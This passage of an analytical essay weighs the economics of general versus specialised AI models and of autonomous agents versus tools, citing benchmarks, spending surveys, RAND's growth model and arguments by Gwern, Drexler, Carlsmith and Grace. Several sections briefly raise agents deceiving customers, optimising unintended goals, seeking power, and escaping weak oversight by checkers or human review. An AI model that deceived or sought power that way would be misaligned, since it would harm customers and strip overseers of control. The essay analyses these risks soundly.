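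Smaller medical studies mostly favour general models. In *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026), ChatGPT scored 72.5% on new photographs of wounds and Claude 62.1%, while MedGemma did no better than plain Gemma 3. *PsychiatryBench* (2025) also found that leading general models did better than the best medical ones. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, MedGemma often came second, but other medical models did no better than several general ones. According to the paper, this doesn't show that medical training is useless, because the models also differed in size and age. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialist models often did better on the type of image they had trained on, but that general models could often catch up with a little extra training.

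In law, how general and specialised models compare depends heavily on the task. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three legal products and ChatGPT on 200 American legal research questions, and all four finished within four points of each other, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). In China, an 8-billion-parameter legal model called LegalOne matched much larger general models in its developers' own tests (*LegalOne*, 2026). *ChJGBench* (2026), which tested models on writing court judgments, found LegalOne competitive in criminal cases but often behind Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in civil and administrative ones. *LexRubric* (2026) found leading general models ahead of most legal models, though many of the legal models were older. In *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026), which covered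 a much narrower subject, a purpose-built model scored 0.68 and the best general models 0.61. The general models included GPT-4o, which was well out of date by then.

In finance, *RealFin* (2026) gave models professional exam questions with some of the necessary information removed. General models did best overall and finance models did worst. But in *FrontierFinance* (2026), a specialised system from the company Samaya scored 56% on 220 investment research tasks. The best general model, Claude Fable 5, scored 49.2% and cost about 2.2 times as much. The paper calls the Samaya system "in-house", so Samaya probably wrote the test too. The system may also run on a general model, as many specialised products do.

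Specialised models have tended to do best in tests that their developers ran or helped to run. Some of that may be bias, but developers can also test a model on the exact job they built it for. A buyer who needs that job done could reasonably trust the result, but an investor who wants to know how widely the model could be used should give it less weight.

### The case for small models

Belcak and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia made the strongest argument against using large general models for everything. They defined a small model as one that runs fast enough for a single user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models below about 10 billion parameters. They argued that agents mostly use language models for repetitive tasks, such as sorting a message into one of six categories or filling in a form in a fixed format, and that a model with broader abilities is no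 better at these tasks.

They also described how a company could switch to small models. The company first records the requests its agent sends to a large model and removes private information. Software then groups similar requests, and the company trains a small model on each common group. Usually 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough for each small model. The large model handles the rest of the requests. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, a 2025 survey, recommended the same arrangement, with large models kept for complex reasoning, long documents and decisions where safety matters.

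If the small model tries every request and passes on a fraction q, the average cost per request is

c = s′ + q × g′,

where s′ and g′ are the costs of one request on the small and large models. If the small model costs a twentieth as much and passes on 20% of requests, c is a quarter of g′. The company saves 75% but still needs the large model for the hardest fifth of its work.

The usual argument for larger models is that they will always outperform smaller ones of the same generation, even at a narrow task. Belcak and colleagues answered that studies of scale assume a fixed design and leave out the extra training that a small model can receive for its one task. Their answer is good for simple steps, but some of their other evidence is weaker because it compares new small models with old large ones. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from two years earlier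 shows that a given level of ability has become cheaper, but it is little evidence of what customers who will pay for the best model available would choose.

Small differences in reliability also add up over a long task. If a small model gets each step right 98% of the time, it completes 20 steps without error in about 67% of attempts. A large model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time succeeds in about 90%. If the small model saves $1 per task, it is worth using only when a failure costs less than about $4. Training the small model on those steps could remove the difference, but a company would have to test that on its own work.

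*A Few Good Clauses* (2026) compared a small model trained on legal documents with leading general models at extracting specified items from contracts. The small model had the best overall score and cost a fraction as much to run. The paper also questions whether ever-larger general models are the best use of capital for business work. They may well not be for contract extraction, but a firm that also wants help with negotiation and research would need several specialised models.

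### Cheap rivals and open-weight models

General models could be the cheapest way to serve most markets and still be a poor investment. A developer recovers its money only if

n × (p − g) > G,

where p is what it earns in each market. With 500 markets and a margin of $12 million in each, it collects $6 billion and makes $1 billion on a $5 billion model. If a rival's similar model pushes the margin down to $8 million, it collects $4 billion and loses $1 billion. Customers get the benefit, as Bresnahan's point about returns to society would suggest.

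Open-weight models make such price cuts more likely. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so any cloud company can run the model and compete on price. In *FrontierFinance*, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3, scored 46.4%, less than three points behind Claude Fable 5, which cost 4.5 times as much. A customer might pay the difference for an important investment decision, but probably not for a routine summary.

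This weakens the case for investing in a leading developer more than the case for general models, because Kimi K3 is also a general model that someone had to pay to train. Open-weight models also make specialised ones much cheaper, because a company can start from a finished general model and train it further on data from its own field, as Google did with MedGemma. Belcak and colleagues estimated that this training takes only a few chip-hours for a small model. S might then fall from $20 million to thousands of dollars plus the cost of preparing the data. Companies could produce thousands of specialised models from a few general ones, and most of the capital would still go to the general models.

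### Conditions that favour each kind

The argument for general models is strongest where work is varied and each task is fairly rare. A law firm may face hundreds of kinds of questions in a year, with too few of each to justify a separate model. General models also have the advantage where a better answer is worth much more than the cost of running the model. This is often true of investment research and difficult diagnoses. Spichak quoted a physician who looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model.

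Specialised models do better where a company repeats one task hundreds of millions of times and a fixed standard is good enough. They also do better where the useful data are private or physical. The developer of a general model cannot download a hospital's scans, a factory's sensor readings or measurements of the forces on a robot's hand. Private documents give specialised models less of an advantage, because a customer can include them in each request to a general model without training anything.

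Some buyers need control over a model more than they need better performance. Sellergren and colleagues recommended MedGemma to those who need a model that never changes, that runs offline or that they can adapt freely. They recommended larger general models to those who want the best broad performance. A hospital might choose MedGemma for that control even if a newer general model read its scans slightly better. The hospital's spending would then count as money for a specialised system, although MedGemma is built on Gemma 3, a general model that Google had to train first.

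## The economic case for agents over tools

The case for expecting developers to turn general models into agents that act alone rests on the claim that customers gain enough from an agent to make up for its mistakes. This is separate from the case for general models over specialised ones, because a developer could try to recover the cost of a general model by selling only a chatbot.

### Time spent waiting for people

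Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would act faster and more cheaply than people using tools, and that they would also become more intelligent because choosing their own actions would help them learn.

The claim about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If people account for a fraction h of the time a job takes, speeding up everything else can make the job at most 1/h times as fast. In Gwern's example, a human overseer causes half the delay in each of a trading program's decisions, so a faster program can at most double the firm's speed.

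This limit matters more as AI improves. Suppose a job takes nine hours of work and one hour of human review. Removing the review would save only 10% of the time. If software cuts the work to one hour and the review still takes an hour, removing the review would double the speed. If software cuts the work to six minutes, removing the review would make the job 11 times as fast.

People may also contribute less as the software improves. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people compete with help from chess programs. At first the players chose most of the moves themselves. Later they mostly picked from the programs' suggestions, and by about 2007 they were losing games through their own errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

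These examples come from fields where one slow decision can lose the contest, but speed matters less in most office work. An insurer that settles claims overnight gains little by settling them in a second, and if one reviewer is too slow, it can hire ten to work in parallel. In such work, paying for review reduces profit more than the delay does, so the case for agents depends on wages and error rates.

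Speed can also make failures worse. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour. Gwern found this unsurprising, since a high-speed trader could not stay profitable with many people checking its orders. He accepted that regulation, unusual cases and fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expected the commercial pressure to persist.

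### Learning by choosing what to do next

Gwern's claim about intelligence is that a system that chooses its own data can learn from far fewer examples. Suppose an engineer wants to know, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a part fails. A plan fixed in advance might require about 1,000 tests, one at each degree. A system that picks each test after seeing the last result can halve the range every time and needs only ten tests, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

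Gwern gives similar examples from statistics, such as medical trials that stop early once the answer is clear. He also includes choices made inside a computation, such as which parts of an image a neural network examines closely or how long it works on a question. He argues that the best agent can never be worse than the best tool, because an agent can always restrict itself to giving answers. He notes that this assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when acting does not help. The argument also leaves out any harm the agent does while learning.

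I̶n̶ practice the claim supports a narrower conclusion than Gwern's.

A tool could recommend each of ten temperatures to test, and a technician could run the tests. Human approval becomes a burden only when a system needs thousands of small experiments, as when it learns to program by running code. Deciding how long to think is also a very limited kind of agency, since a chatbot can do it and still wait for the user's next message. Agents' advantage in learning is a good reason for developers to give models freedom during training and research, but a weaker reason for customers to let them sign contracts.

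### The cost of spelling everything out

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, bases the case for agents on the prohibitive cost of writing instructions for every situation that might arise. In Thompson's analogy, a lawyer with a noisy car finds it cheaper to ask a mechanic to fix the noise than to research the fault and dictate the repair.

A task with 20 decision points and three possible conditions at each can unfold in 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, ways. But if the right response at each point depends only on the current condition, 60 rules are enough, and ordinary software can follow them. Delegating to an agent is most valuable when earlier events change what should happen later, or when nobody can list the conditions in advance.

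A customer who saves effort by letting an agent choose its method also gives up some control over how the work is done. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) explain this drawback through the economics of contracts. An employer cannot write a contract that covers everything an employee might face, and a developer who sets a reward for an AI system has the same problem. The system may then optimise something other than what the developer wanted.

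Hadfield and Koh also describe an incentive to use agents in bargaining, where people often do better if they send a representative who is less desperate for a deal. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 120 for something that its owner would sell for as little as 80. If the buyer uses an agent that will refuse any price above 90, and the owner knows this, the owner may accept 90. A tool that only recommends refusing is less effective, because the owner knows that the buyer can ignore it. If the owner also uses an agent, and it will refuse anything below 110, they make no deal and lose the 40 they could have shared. Each side can therefore have a reason to use an agent even though both would be better off if neither did.

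Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written widely on AI risk, made a broader case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). His argument concerns systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would affect those plans. One of its premises is that people will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. Carlsmith thought this about 80% likely, assuming that the systems become feasible and affordable. He gave three reasons:

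- Planning systems are useful, because many valuable tasks require a series of decisions that respond to events.
- The most efficient way to develop advanced abilities may be to train a planning system, even for a task that does not strictly need one.
- Planning may emerge as a by-product when developers train a system to do sophisticated work.

Only Carlsmith's argument from usefulness depends on what customers want, so evidence that few of them want autonomous systems would weaken Carlsmith's case without refuting it. If planning is a by-product of training, a developer could produce a planning system while trying to make a better tool. But a model that can plan still needs permission and software to act, and a developer who sells only a chatbot can withhold both.

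### Bounded services and short-term aims

Drexler gave the most developed reply to these arguments. He thought a collection of AI services, including the service of developing new ones, could meet all of an economy's demand for AI. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translating a document and designing a bridge are both examples. Agents can also be services, so Drexler's objection is to the idea that useful AI requires an agent with open-ended goals.

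Drexler distinguished tactical decisions from strategic ones. A company may need software to make a tactical decision within milliseconds, but its directors can usually take a week over a strategic one, with AI systems advising them. Drexler therefore thought competition would give companies little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. He also thought people could guide and monitor AI research without approving every step, which answers part of Gwern's argument about delay.

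The reply works well against the idea that efficiency requires one all-purpose agent in charge of everything, but less well against the agents developers now sell. Hadfield and Koh cite a proposed instruction for an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. This task has a bounded result, budget and deadline, so it could count as a service. But the instruction leaves the method almost entirely open, and an agent could pursue it by finding a better product or by deceiving customers. Limits on money and time reduce the damage an agent can do, but they don't determine how it behaves.

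*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that Drexler's report neglected foundation models. Many readers had pictured developers training a separate model from scratch for each task. A developer who instead builds thousands of services on one model may give them all the same flaw. The services also inherit the model's broad knowledge, as the car dealership's chatbot did, though each can still do only one job.

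The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022) that extra skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the time horizon lengthens. Unlike the consequences of a chess move, the effects of a merger over ten years depend on too many unpredictable causes for anyone to calculate. They expected firms to gain most from specialised systems with short-term aims, supervised by people who set the long-term strategy. A chief executive with such systems might do about as well as an AI system with long-term goals of its own.

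Short-term aims are also easier to train for, since a ten-year strategy produces only one result per decade to learn from. But what counts as short-term may change, because a developer could link many tasks like those of OpenAI's "research intern" into a longer project. Barak and Edelman also compare AI with people who have good AI advisers. That comparison doesn't show that firms will keep paying those people if an agent performs nearly as well at a fraction of the cost.

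In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, questioned how much the market rewards goal-directedness. She distinguished systems that behave in a goal-directed way from systems that consistently maximise some measure of value. An accounts agent might chase unpaid invoices every day by following learned habits, without ever considering whether taking over the bank would help. Customers would pay for that behaviour but may have no use for a consistent maximiser. Grace thought the economic pressure toward goal-directedness was real but of uncertain strength, and that it might produce only systems much less goal-directed than the dangerous kind.

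Her position is compatible with most of Gwern's. AI Impacts' *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?*, a one-sentence entry that Grace last edited in 2024, accepts that AI systems which pursue preferences will often be more commercially desirable than tools. The remaining disagreement is about whether an agent good enough to sell must also be a relentless optimiser. If mild goal-directedness is enough for most jobs, investors can fund many agents without funding the kind that Carlsmith fears. Economic theory cannot determine how much is enough, because that depends on how the systems work and, to some extent, on which ones customers buy.

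### The pressure to replace workers

Some economists argue that markets favour AI that replaces people even when AI that helps them would be more valuable. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson argued that technologists, executives and policymakers all have excessive incentives to automate work. Researchers often measure progress by comparing machines with people, which encourages imitation. Executives can cut their wage bill by replacing a worker with a machine, whereas combining the two in a new way requires redesigning the work. Governments tend to tax wages more heavily than equipment.

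In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and two colleagues estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25% or more, but equipment and software at only about 5% after a 2017 reform. Suppose a job takes $100 worth of resources if a worker does it and $110 if a machine does. With taxes of 25% and 5%, the worker costs the firm $125 and the machine costs $115.50. The firm therefore buys the machine, even though society uses more resources to get the same work done.

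Some evidence suggests that employers are using AI this way. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where firms mainly used AI to automate tasks, while employment was stable or growing where AI mainly supported workers. An August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19%. Other changes, such as slower hiring by technology firms, may explain part of the gap.

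The pressure to replace workers favours autonomy, because a system that needs a person working alongside it has not replaced that person. It does not particularly favour generality, since a factory robot can replace a welder without being able to do anything else. But office workers usually do a mixture of tasks, so a firm that wants to replace one is more likely to use a general model.

Tools may also become more attractive as they improve. According to Catalini and colleagues, a model by Agrawal and others treats AI as a tool that replaces effort but depends on human judgement about what to do, so better tools make judgement more valuable and full automation less likely. But Catalini and colleagues expect agents to learn much of that judgement once somebody can measure its results. Acemoglu expects AI to add at most 0.66% to productivity over ten years, and probably less than 0.53%, because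 many tasks depend on context and lack a clear measure of success. Markets could therefore favour replacing workers even if doing so raises productivity fairly little.

### When an agent is worth its failures

A simple decision shows how these considerations combine. Suppose a completed task is worth 100 to a firm. A worker with a tool always succeeds but needs 40 of paid time, which leaves a gain of 60. An agent succeeds 90% of the time and needs 5 of review. When it fails, the firm gets nothing for the task and a loss of L follows. Ignoring the cost of running the models, the agent's average gain is

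0.9 × 100 − 5 − 0.1 × L = 85 − 0.1L.

The agent is the better choice when a failure would cost less than 250. It therefore suits drafting a routine report, where a failure might waste an hour of someone's time, but not making a payment that could go to the wrong account and cost 1,000.

More generally, if V is the value of the task, h the human time needed with a tool, r the cost of review and p the agent's success rate, the agent pays when

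L < (h − r) / (1 − p) − V.

Small changes in reliability have a large effect on the result, because 1 − p is in the denominator.

| Agent's success rate | Cost of review | Agent pays if a failure costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 5 | 0 |
| 80% | 5 | 75 |
| 90% | 20 | 100 |
| 90% | 5 | 250 |
| 95% | 5 | 600 |
| 99% | 5 | 3,400 |

An agent that fails more than 35% of the time isn't worth using here, even if its failures do no further harm. As reliability rises from 90% to 99%, the tolerable loss per failure rises almost fourteenfold. A developer that makes its agent slightly more reliable may therefore make it worth using for many new tasks at once, including some where a failure does serious damage.

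So far the firm has borne the whole loss. If it bears only 40% and the rest falls on customers or strangers, it compares 0.4 × L with 250 and uses the agent whenever L is below 625. For any task with L between 250 and 625, the firm gains less than the others lose.

If L = 500, the firm expects 85 − 0.1 × 200 = 65 from the agent, 5 more than from the tool. Other people's expected loss is 0.1 × 300 = 30. Switching to the agent therefore makes society 25 worse off per task. This is the cost C that Naudé's private decision-maker ignores. If L were spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 across the firm's tasks, society would be best off if the firm used agents for 25% of those tasks, but the firm would use agents for 62.5%.

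Better review can help both the firm and everyone else. If spending 15 on review instead of 5 raised the agent's success rate to 97%, its average gain would be 82 − 0.03L. At L = 500, society as a whole would gain 67, so the agent would now beat the tool. The firm would also choose the heavier review, because its expected gain would rise from 65 to 76. It would still overuse the agent, but only when failures are costlier, with L between about 733 and 1,833.

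Liability rules can make firms bear more of the ordinary losses, but they cannot make a firm pay more than it has. A company worth $1 billion that causes $100 billion of harm can pay for at most 1% of it. The incentive to use agents too often is therefore strongest where the possible failures are catastrophic.

### What it costs to check the work

The decision above treats the cost of review as a fixed number. Catalini and colleagues argue that this cost will limit the use of agents, because the price of computing keeps falling while checking still takes the time of experienced people. They write the cost of verifying a task as

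c = w × t / S,

where w is the expert's wage, t is the time before an error would show itself and S is the expert's experience. A firm can afford to check the task only if c is below some budget B.

In an invented example, a wage of 100, a delay of 20 and experience of 4 give a checking cost of 500, which is more than the firm can afford if its budget is 300. Better monitoring that halves the delay would reduce the cost to 250 and make checking worthwhile. Hiring someone with twice the experience may not help, because if their wage is 250, the cost rises to 625.

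The formula helps explain which products sold first. Catalini and colleagues point out that early commercial AI produced chat replies, images and short pieces of code, all of which a user can check in seconds. For longer and more consequential work, checking may cost more than the agent saves. This is probably the best economic reply to Gwern, because it applies even if agents are fast, cheap and intelligent.

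The same paper explains why firms may use agents they cannot check. When automation is cheap but verification is unaffordable, a firm can skip verification, keep the savings and leave much of the risk to others. High verification costs could therefore lead to fewer agents or to more unchecked ones. In the inequality above, which of these happens depends on how much of L the firm expects to pay.

Firms may try using a second AI system to check an agent's work. If the agent makes a mistake in 10% of tasks and an independent checker misses 10% of those mistakes, only 1% of tasks end in an undetected error. But two systems built on similar models may have the same blind spots. If the checker misses 80% of the mistakes, the figure rises to 8%, and the firm may wrongly believe it has solved the problem.

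Human checking could also become more expensive. Catalini and colleagues argue that people learn to recognise errors by doing routine work early in their careers. A firm that gives this work to agents saves money now but trains fewer of the experts it will need later. Each firm has a reason to let others do the training, since trained workers can leave.

The paper's warnings about the whole economy deserve more caution than its account of verification. Its production function counts only the agent labour that people can verify, so unchecked work adds nothing to useful output. But unchecked answers are often correct, and customers benefit from them. The paper also doesn't estimate how quickly verification costs are changing. Its mechanism is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that unchecked agents will consume more value than they create.

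### RAND's estimate of the gains

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, RAND economist Sytsma (2025) tried to estimate how much an economy would gain by allowing AI agents. Sytsma compared two hypothetical futures from 2025 to 2045: a "Tool World", where AI only helps people, and an "Agent World", where AI can also do whole jobs and conduct research on its own.

The two worlds have different production functions, which are equations for turning inputs into output:

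Tool World: Y = Kᵅ (A × H)¹⁻ᵅ

Agent World: Y = Kᵅ [A × (H + ωN)]¹⁻ᵅ

Y is output, K is physical capital, A is the level of technology and H is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of workers each agent equals. Sytsma set α, the weight of capital, at 0.35. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and adds 20 agents that each equal five workers. Effective labour doubles, and if capital and technology stay the same, output is multiplied by 2⁰·⁶⁵, an increase of about 57%.

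Agents also create a loop. The economy spends part of its output on computing hardware, and the number of agents is

N = χ × C,

where C is the stock of hardware and χ is how many agents each unit can run. The agents raise output, which pays for more hardware and therefore more agents. Hardware prices fall by 15% a year until they reach 1% of their 2025 level. After a "takeoff" year, cheaper hardware also raises χ. In the strongest version, a halving of the price, which takes a little over four years, lets the same spending support four times as many new agents. It buys twice as much hardware, and each unit runs twice as many agents.

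Research adds to the growth. In both worlds, technology advances faster with more research effort, but new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. AI tools make each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. Autonomous agents join the research workforce, so research effort can grow much faster than the human population.

Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities. Sytsma therefore ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn from wide ranges.

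| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Workers that one agent equals in ordinary production | 1 to 10 |
| Researchers that one agent equals | 1 to 20 |
| Share of output spent on computing hardware | 0.3% to 10% |
| Agents supported by one unit of hardware | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
| Earliest takeoff year | 2026 to 2030 |
| Response of agent numbers to cheaper hardware | 0.1 to 1 |

The main text gives a range of 1 to 10 for the research figure, while the table and appendix give 1 to 20. The paper also gives two rates for hardware wear, 10% and 15% a year. Sytsma labels several of the ranges highly speculative or pure speculation.

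On average, Agent World grew by 5.8% a year and Tool World by 2.0%, a difference of 3.8 percentage points. The median difference was 2.6 points. Tool World grew slightly faster in about 2% of the runs, where hardware was scarce and agents were inefficient. The number of agents that each unit of hardware could run had the most influence on the result, followed by factors such as spending on hardware.

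The report variously puts Agent World's economy in 2045 at three times, 3.6 times and nearly four times the size of Tool World's, and its results table gives 3.55. These figures are averages, and a few runs with explosive growth raise them a great deal. Compounding the median growth rates of 4.6% and 2.0% over 20 years gives a ratio of about 1.65. That ratio describes a typical run better than a tripling does, and an economy 65% larger would still be an enormous gain.

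Much of the difference in growth follows from how the report defines the two worlds. Human population limits growth only in Tool World, so Sytsma calls Agent World's faster growth unsurprising. The model also assumes that agents are perfect substitutes for human labour and that each is at least as productive as an average worker. If agents needed people to do part of every job, the shortage of people would slow growth in Agent World too.

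Tool World and Agent World differ in generality as well as autonomy, because Tool World has narrow systems while Agent World has artificial general intelligence. A chatbot that can do nearly any intellectual task but waits for approval before acting belongs in neither world. The 3.8 points therefore include the value of greater ability and overstate what an economy would lose by requiring people to approve capable systems' actions.

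Most importantly, the model assumes that developers have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, which sets L at zero in the earlier decision. It estimates the incentive to build agents, not what would happen if people built them. Even so, the incentive may not justify the risk. Sytsma calculated that safety or other benefits worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the 2025 economy, depending on how cautious the decision-maker is, would be enough to make Tool World the better choice through 2045. He considered that a fairly low bar if the danger is human extinction.

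Sytsma also estimated that bringing the takeoff forward by one year was worth about 60% of a year's output in the median run, or about 5% for each month. That gain is to the whole economy, and a developer could collect only part of it. But even 1% of the value of one month would be about 0.05% of annual output, or roughly $15 billion in an economy the size of the United States.

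## What customers have paid for

If the economic case for agents is right, customers should buy them first for work where a failure does little harm and a person can easily check the result. Sales in 2026 broadly fit that pattern. Businesses spent most heavily on products that write code, which they can test, and on assistants that answer employees' questions, which mostly leave the next action to a person. There is much less evidence that the spending has raised profits.

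### Menlo's estimate of business spending

The most detailed estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Its November 2026 report put businesses' annual spending on using AI at $176.8 billion by September, up from $33 billion a year earlier, according to *Компании увеличили расходы на внедрение ИИ в 5,4 раза* (2026) on the Russian site ixbt. Applications accounted for $77.3 billion. Businesses spent $34 billion of that on coding and $25 billion on assistants, together 76%, but only $3.7 billion on healthcare. The remaining $99.5 billion of the overall total presumably went mostly to renting models directly and to the infrastructure for building on them.

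Menlo surveyed nearly 400 American executives who oversee AI adoption and more than $4 billion of combined spending. It estimated the whole market from their answers, companies' published accounts and other data. Even if all of the $4 billion went on AI, it would be only about 2% of the estimated total, so the estimate depends heavily on how Menlo scaled up. The 2025 baseline is also uncertain, because Menlo Ventures (2025) earlier estimated that year's spending at $37 billion, which would make the growth 4.8-fold instead of 5.4-fold.

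Menlo's stake in Anthropic is a good reason to look for other data. Ramp, which manages business expenses, can see what its American customers pay. Their monthly AI spending quadrupled between February 2025 and February 2026, according to Ramp (2026), so growth on the scale Menlo describes is plausible.

Investors' surveys disagree about which developer is ahead. Menlo put Anthropic's share of what businesses pay to call models from their own software at 55%, and OpenAI's at 31%. Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, put OpenAI's share of spending on models at about 56%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. That survey was earlier and covered only 100 executives at very large companies. In Ramp's data, 43.8% of businesses paid Anthropic in September 2026 and 40.6% paid OpenAI, Big Technology reported. The ranking matters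 little here because both companies sell general-purpose models.

Estimates of the whole market differ far more, because researchers count different things. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compared 2025 estimates ranging from Menlo's $37 billion to the research firm Gartner's $1.478 trillion, which includes data centres and chips. Gartner (2026) forecast total spending of $2.6 trillion for 2026, but only $32.6 billion for AI models. Anthropic's revenue alone had passed $32.6 billion by the end of September, so Gartner either defines the category narrowly or underestimated its growth.

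Menlo attributes much of the growth to agents. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, agent traffic had grown 37-fold since February and made up about 80% of tokens. But many businesses don't go through OpenRouter and buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

Tokens also measure computing, not the number of jobs. If an agent uses 100 times as many tokens on a job as a chatbot uses on a reply, agents could account for 80% of tokens while doing about 4% of the jobs. Some of the computing was wasted. SemiAnalysis reported that Meta employees competed on an internal ranking of token use, and that some had agents do research for hours just to use up tokens.

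### More agents, but no wider effect on profits

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. It defines agents as systems built on foundation models that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves. Among respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% reported scaling agents (using them widely, beyond a trial) in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. Chatbots were still more common than agents. About 47% of all respondents reported scaling chatbots, compared with roughly 20% for coding agents.

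The wider use of agents did not show up in profits. Only 37% of respondents credited AI with any of their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025. The share who saw significant value and credited AI with at least 5% of profit stayed at about 6%. These figures are respondents' impressions, not audited results, and they cover companies of every size, so they could hide gains at the large companies where agents spread. However, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, so respondents were not simply sceptical about AI.

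The returns companies report can depend heavily on a survey's wording. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* found that 80% of organisations reported measurable returns from agents. When the investment firm Battery Ventures surveyed 100 technology leaders, only 16% saw positive returns on more than half of their AI projects, and 94% lacked a consistent way to measure returns. A company with one profitable project and nine failures could report measurable returns in the first survey and still fall outside the 16% in the second.

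So far, few companies seem to be paying for AI by cutting staff. In McKinsey's survey, 14% of respondents whose organisations use AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year, although 32% had expected this in 2025. Menlo found that 55% of the increase in spending came from new budgets. The incentive to replace workers may still be strong, since 39% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year.

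### More code than finished software

Software development allows a more direct test, because programmers leave a record at each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They used Microsoft's records to see when developers adopted AI tools, and compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

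The first generation of tools completes code as a programmer types, the second edits code alongside the programmer, and the third takes a task and works alone until it finishes. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three.

| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
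| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, because someone still has to review the changes and manage the release. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human work that follows. In a simplified, one-stage version of their model,

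1/Y³ = 0.5/X³ + 0.5/H³,

where X is the supply of code, H is the human effort at the next stage and Y is the finished output. The equal weights are only for illustration, while the power of 3 follows from the estimate of 0.25. If X and H both start at 1, doubling the supply of code raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%.

Finished software also needs users. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

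The study has some weaknesses as a guide to what business customers get for their money. Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, although the researchers found no difference in trends before adoption. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. This could matter, since 32% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because coding agents let them build it.

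If human review limits output, Gwern's argument about delay applies here too, and buyers disappointed with today's coding agents could end up paying for more autonomous ones.

### What people still approve

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 prominent general-purpose agents that were on sale or otherwise publicly available at the end of 2025. It grades their autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes.

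| Type of product | Number | Usual autonomy | Typical human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | Levels 1 to 3 | Gives an instruction, then reviews the result before the next one |
| Browser agents | 5 | Levels 4 to 5 | Sets a task, and in some products approves logins or payments |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | Levels 1 to 2 during set-up, often 3 to 5 in use | Chooses the triggers, permissions and limits in advance |

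Products with similar abilities differ in how much approval they require. Three agents that work through a programmer's command line require approval before they edit files or run commands. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent requires approval before completing a purchase, but Perplexity's Comet browser runs without such checks once a user has started it. HubSpot's business agents require approval by default, although a customer can set them to run automatically when data change. Twenty of the 30 products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent, while four that run autonomously do not.

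Developers publish little about safety. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 products and found nothing for 135 of the 240 items. They found no internal safety results for 25 products and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four products had a detailed safety document about the agent itself rather than its underlying model. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight categories.

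Developers may have run unpublished tests, and the index leaves out agents built for a single field and everything released in 2026. Still, a firm that wanted failure rates for most of these products would have to measure them itself or trust the seller.

### Bounded jobs and open-ended aims

An agent can work with very little supervision and still have a small job. A customer can delegate a bounded job, such as "Fix the bug that charges customers twice", which has a recognisable end and a result the customer can judge. A customer can also delegate an open-ended aim, such as "Make this company more profitable", which leaves the agent to decide what to work on and is never finished.

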